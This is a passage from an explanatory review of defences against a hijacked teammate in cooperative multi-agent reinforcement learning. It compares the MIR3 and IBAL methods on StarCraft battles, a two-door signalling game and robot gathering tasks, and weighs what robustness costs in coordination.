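The reasoning is that a hostile agent can affect its teammates only by changing what they observe, so it has less power over them if their actions depend less on their observations. But the penalty does not distinguish between sources of information. A Marine that shoots when it sees an enemy is penalised as much as one that follows a teammate, provided the mutual information is the same.

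The two-door game shows what this can cost. Suppose the team earns 1 for winning, agent 1 always opens the right door, and agent 2 pays the penalty for depending on the message. Its best policy is then to follow the message with probability

$$q = \frac{2^{1/\lambda}}{1 + 2^{1/\lambda}}.$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Wins with honest messages | Wins with inverted messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
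| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 59% | 41% |

For every extra game the team wins under attack, it loses one more when there is no attack. Relying less on the message therefore helps only if the attacker inverts more than half of all messages. This trade-off is the worst case, because agent 2 has no other source of information. If agent 2 could also see the door dimly, a defence that reduced only its reliance on the message would lose fewer games when there is no attack.

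StarCraft squads have such alternatives. On a map with four Marines against three, a small penalty improved robustness and slightly improved performance without an attack. Both collapsed once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeded 0.0005, because it reduced dependence so much that the agents could no longer use the information they needed to fight.

MIR3 faced a harder test than IBAL. After each team finished training, a new attacker took over one agent and learned to make that team lose. The researchers also gave StarCraft squads an extra unit because the battles were otherwise unwinnable, which partly separates the effect of the attacker's actions from the effect of losing an ally. MIR3 outperformed defences that had trained against attackers, which broke down easily against the new ones. In a task where ten real robots had to gather in one place, MIR3 earned 14.29% more reward than the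 next best method.

Lee and colleagues cite MIR3 but did not include it in their comparison. The omission matters because MIR3 targets dependence directly and does not prepare squads for low-value actions. If MIR3 protected squads from the interaction-breaking attack, excessive dependence would be a more plausible cause of the other squads' failures. The existing results do not show whether MIR3 or IBAL is the better defence, because MIR3 squads have not faced hidden teammates and IBAL squads have not faced an attacker trained against them.

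### What less dependence costs in coordination

In some tasks, agents can't depend much less on their teammates. *Position* (2026), a paper on how teams coordinate after training, points out that as agents become more tightly coupled, the right action for each depends more on what the others do. It proposes that teams exchange information periodically while they act, to restore coordination when conditions change. This would keep the benefits of dependence but also give an attacker another channel to corrupt.

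IBAL did not clearly reduce performance in unattacked battles. Its squads won 99% of these battles on the original StarCraft maps, compared with 97% for ordinary squads, although results this close to 100% leave little room for differences. On SMACv2, which left more room for improvement, they outperformed ordinary squads by 6 to 23 percentage points. SMACv2's random unit types and positions may make fixed habits less useful, so training with varied disruptions could help even without an attacker.

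Teams can still succeed at most of these tasks after losing a teammate, however. An IBAL squad on 2s3z won 81.7% of battles with four of its five units. When two units were missing, no method could win on any of the four smallest maps. In foraging, the attack cut IBAL's success rate by 13 percentage points with five agents but by only 1 with ten and 3 with fifteen. Larger teams have more agents to spare, but the attack also changed a smaller share of their actions, because it replaced about one action per step on average regardless of team size.

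Training can also become too disruptive. On 2s3z, IBAL worked best with at most one agent in $G_1$, and larger groups made it harder for the squad to learn. Hiding too many observation entries also made learning harder. If a task needs every agent's contribution, there might be few useful attacks between those too weak for the agents to learn from and those that make success impossible.

The squads' behaviour suggests that IBAL may make units' dependence on one another more flexible rather than reduce it. When a Marine on 8m was disabled, badly hurt units fell back, a healthier one held the front, and the rest concentrated their fire. On MMM, a squad that had lost its Medivac sometimes attacked the enemy's Medivac to even the odds. These units still relied on one another, but in a different arrangement. Lee and colleagues did not measure how much information the actions of IBAL squads share,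 so their results cannot show whether units depend less on their teammates or have learned to change which ones they depend on.
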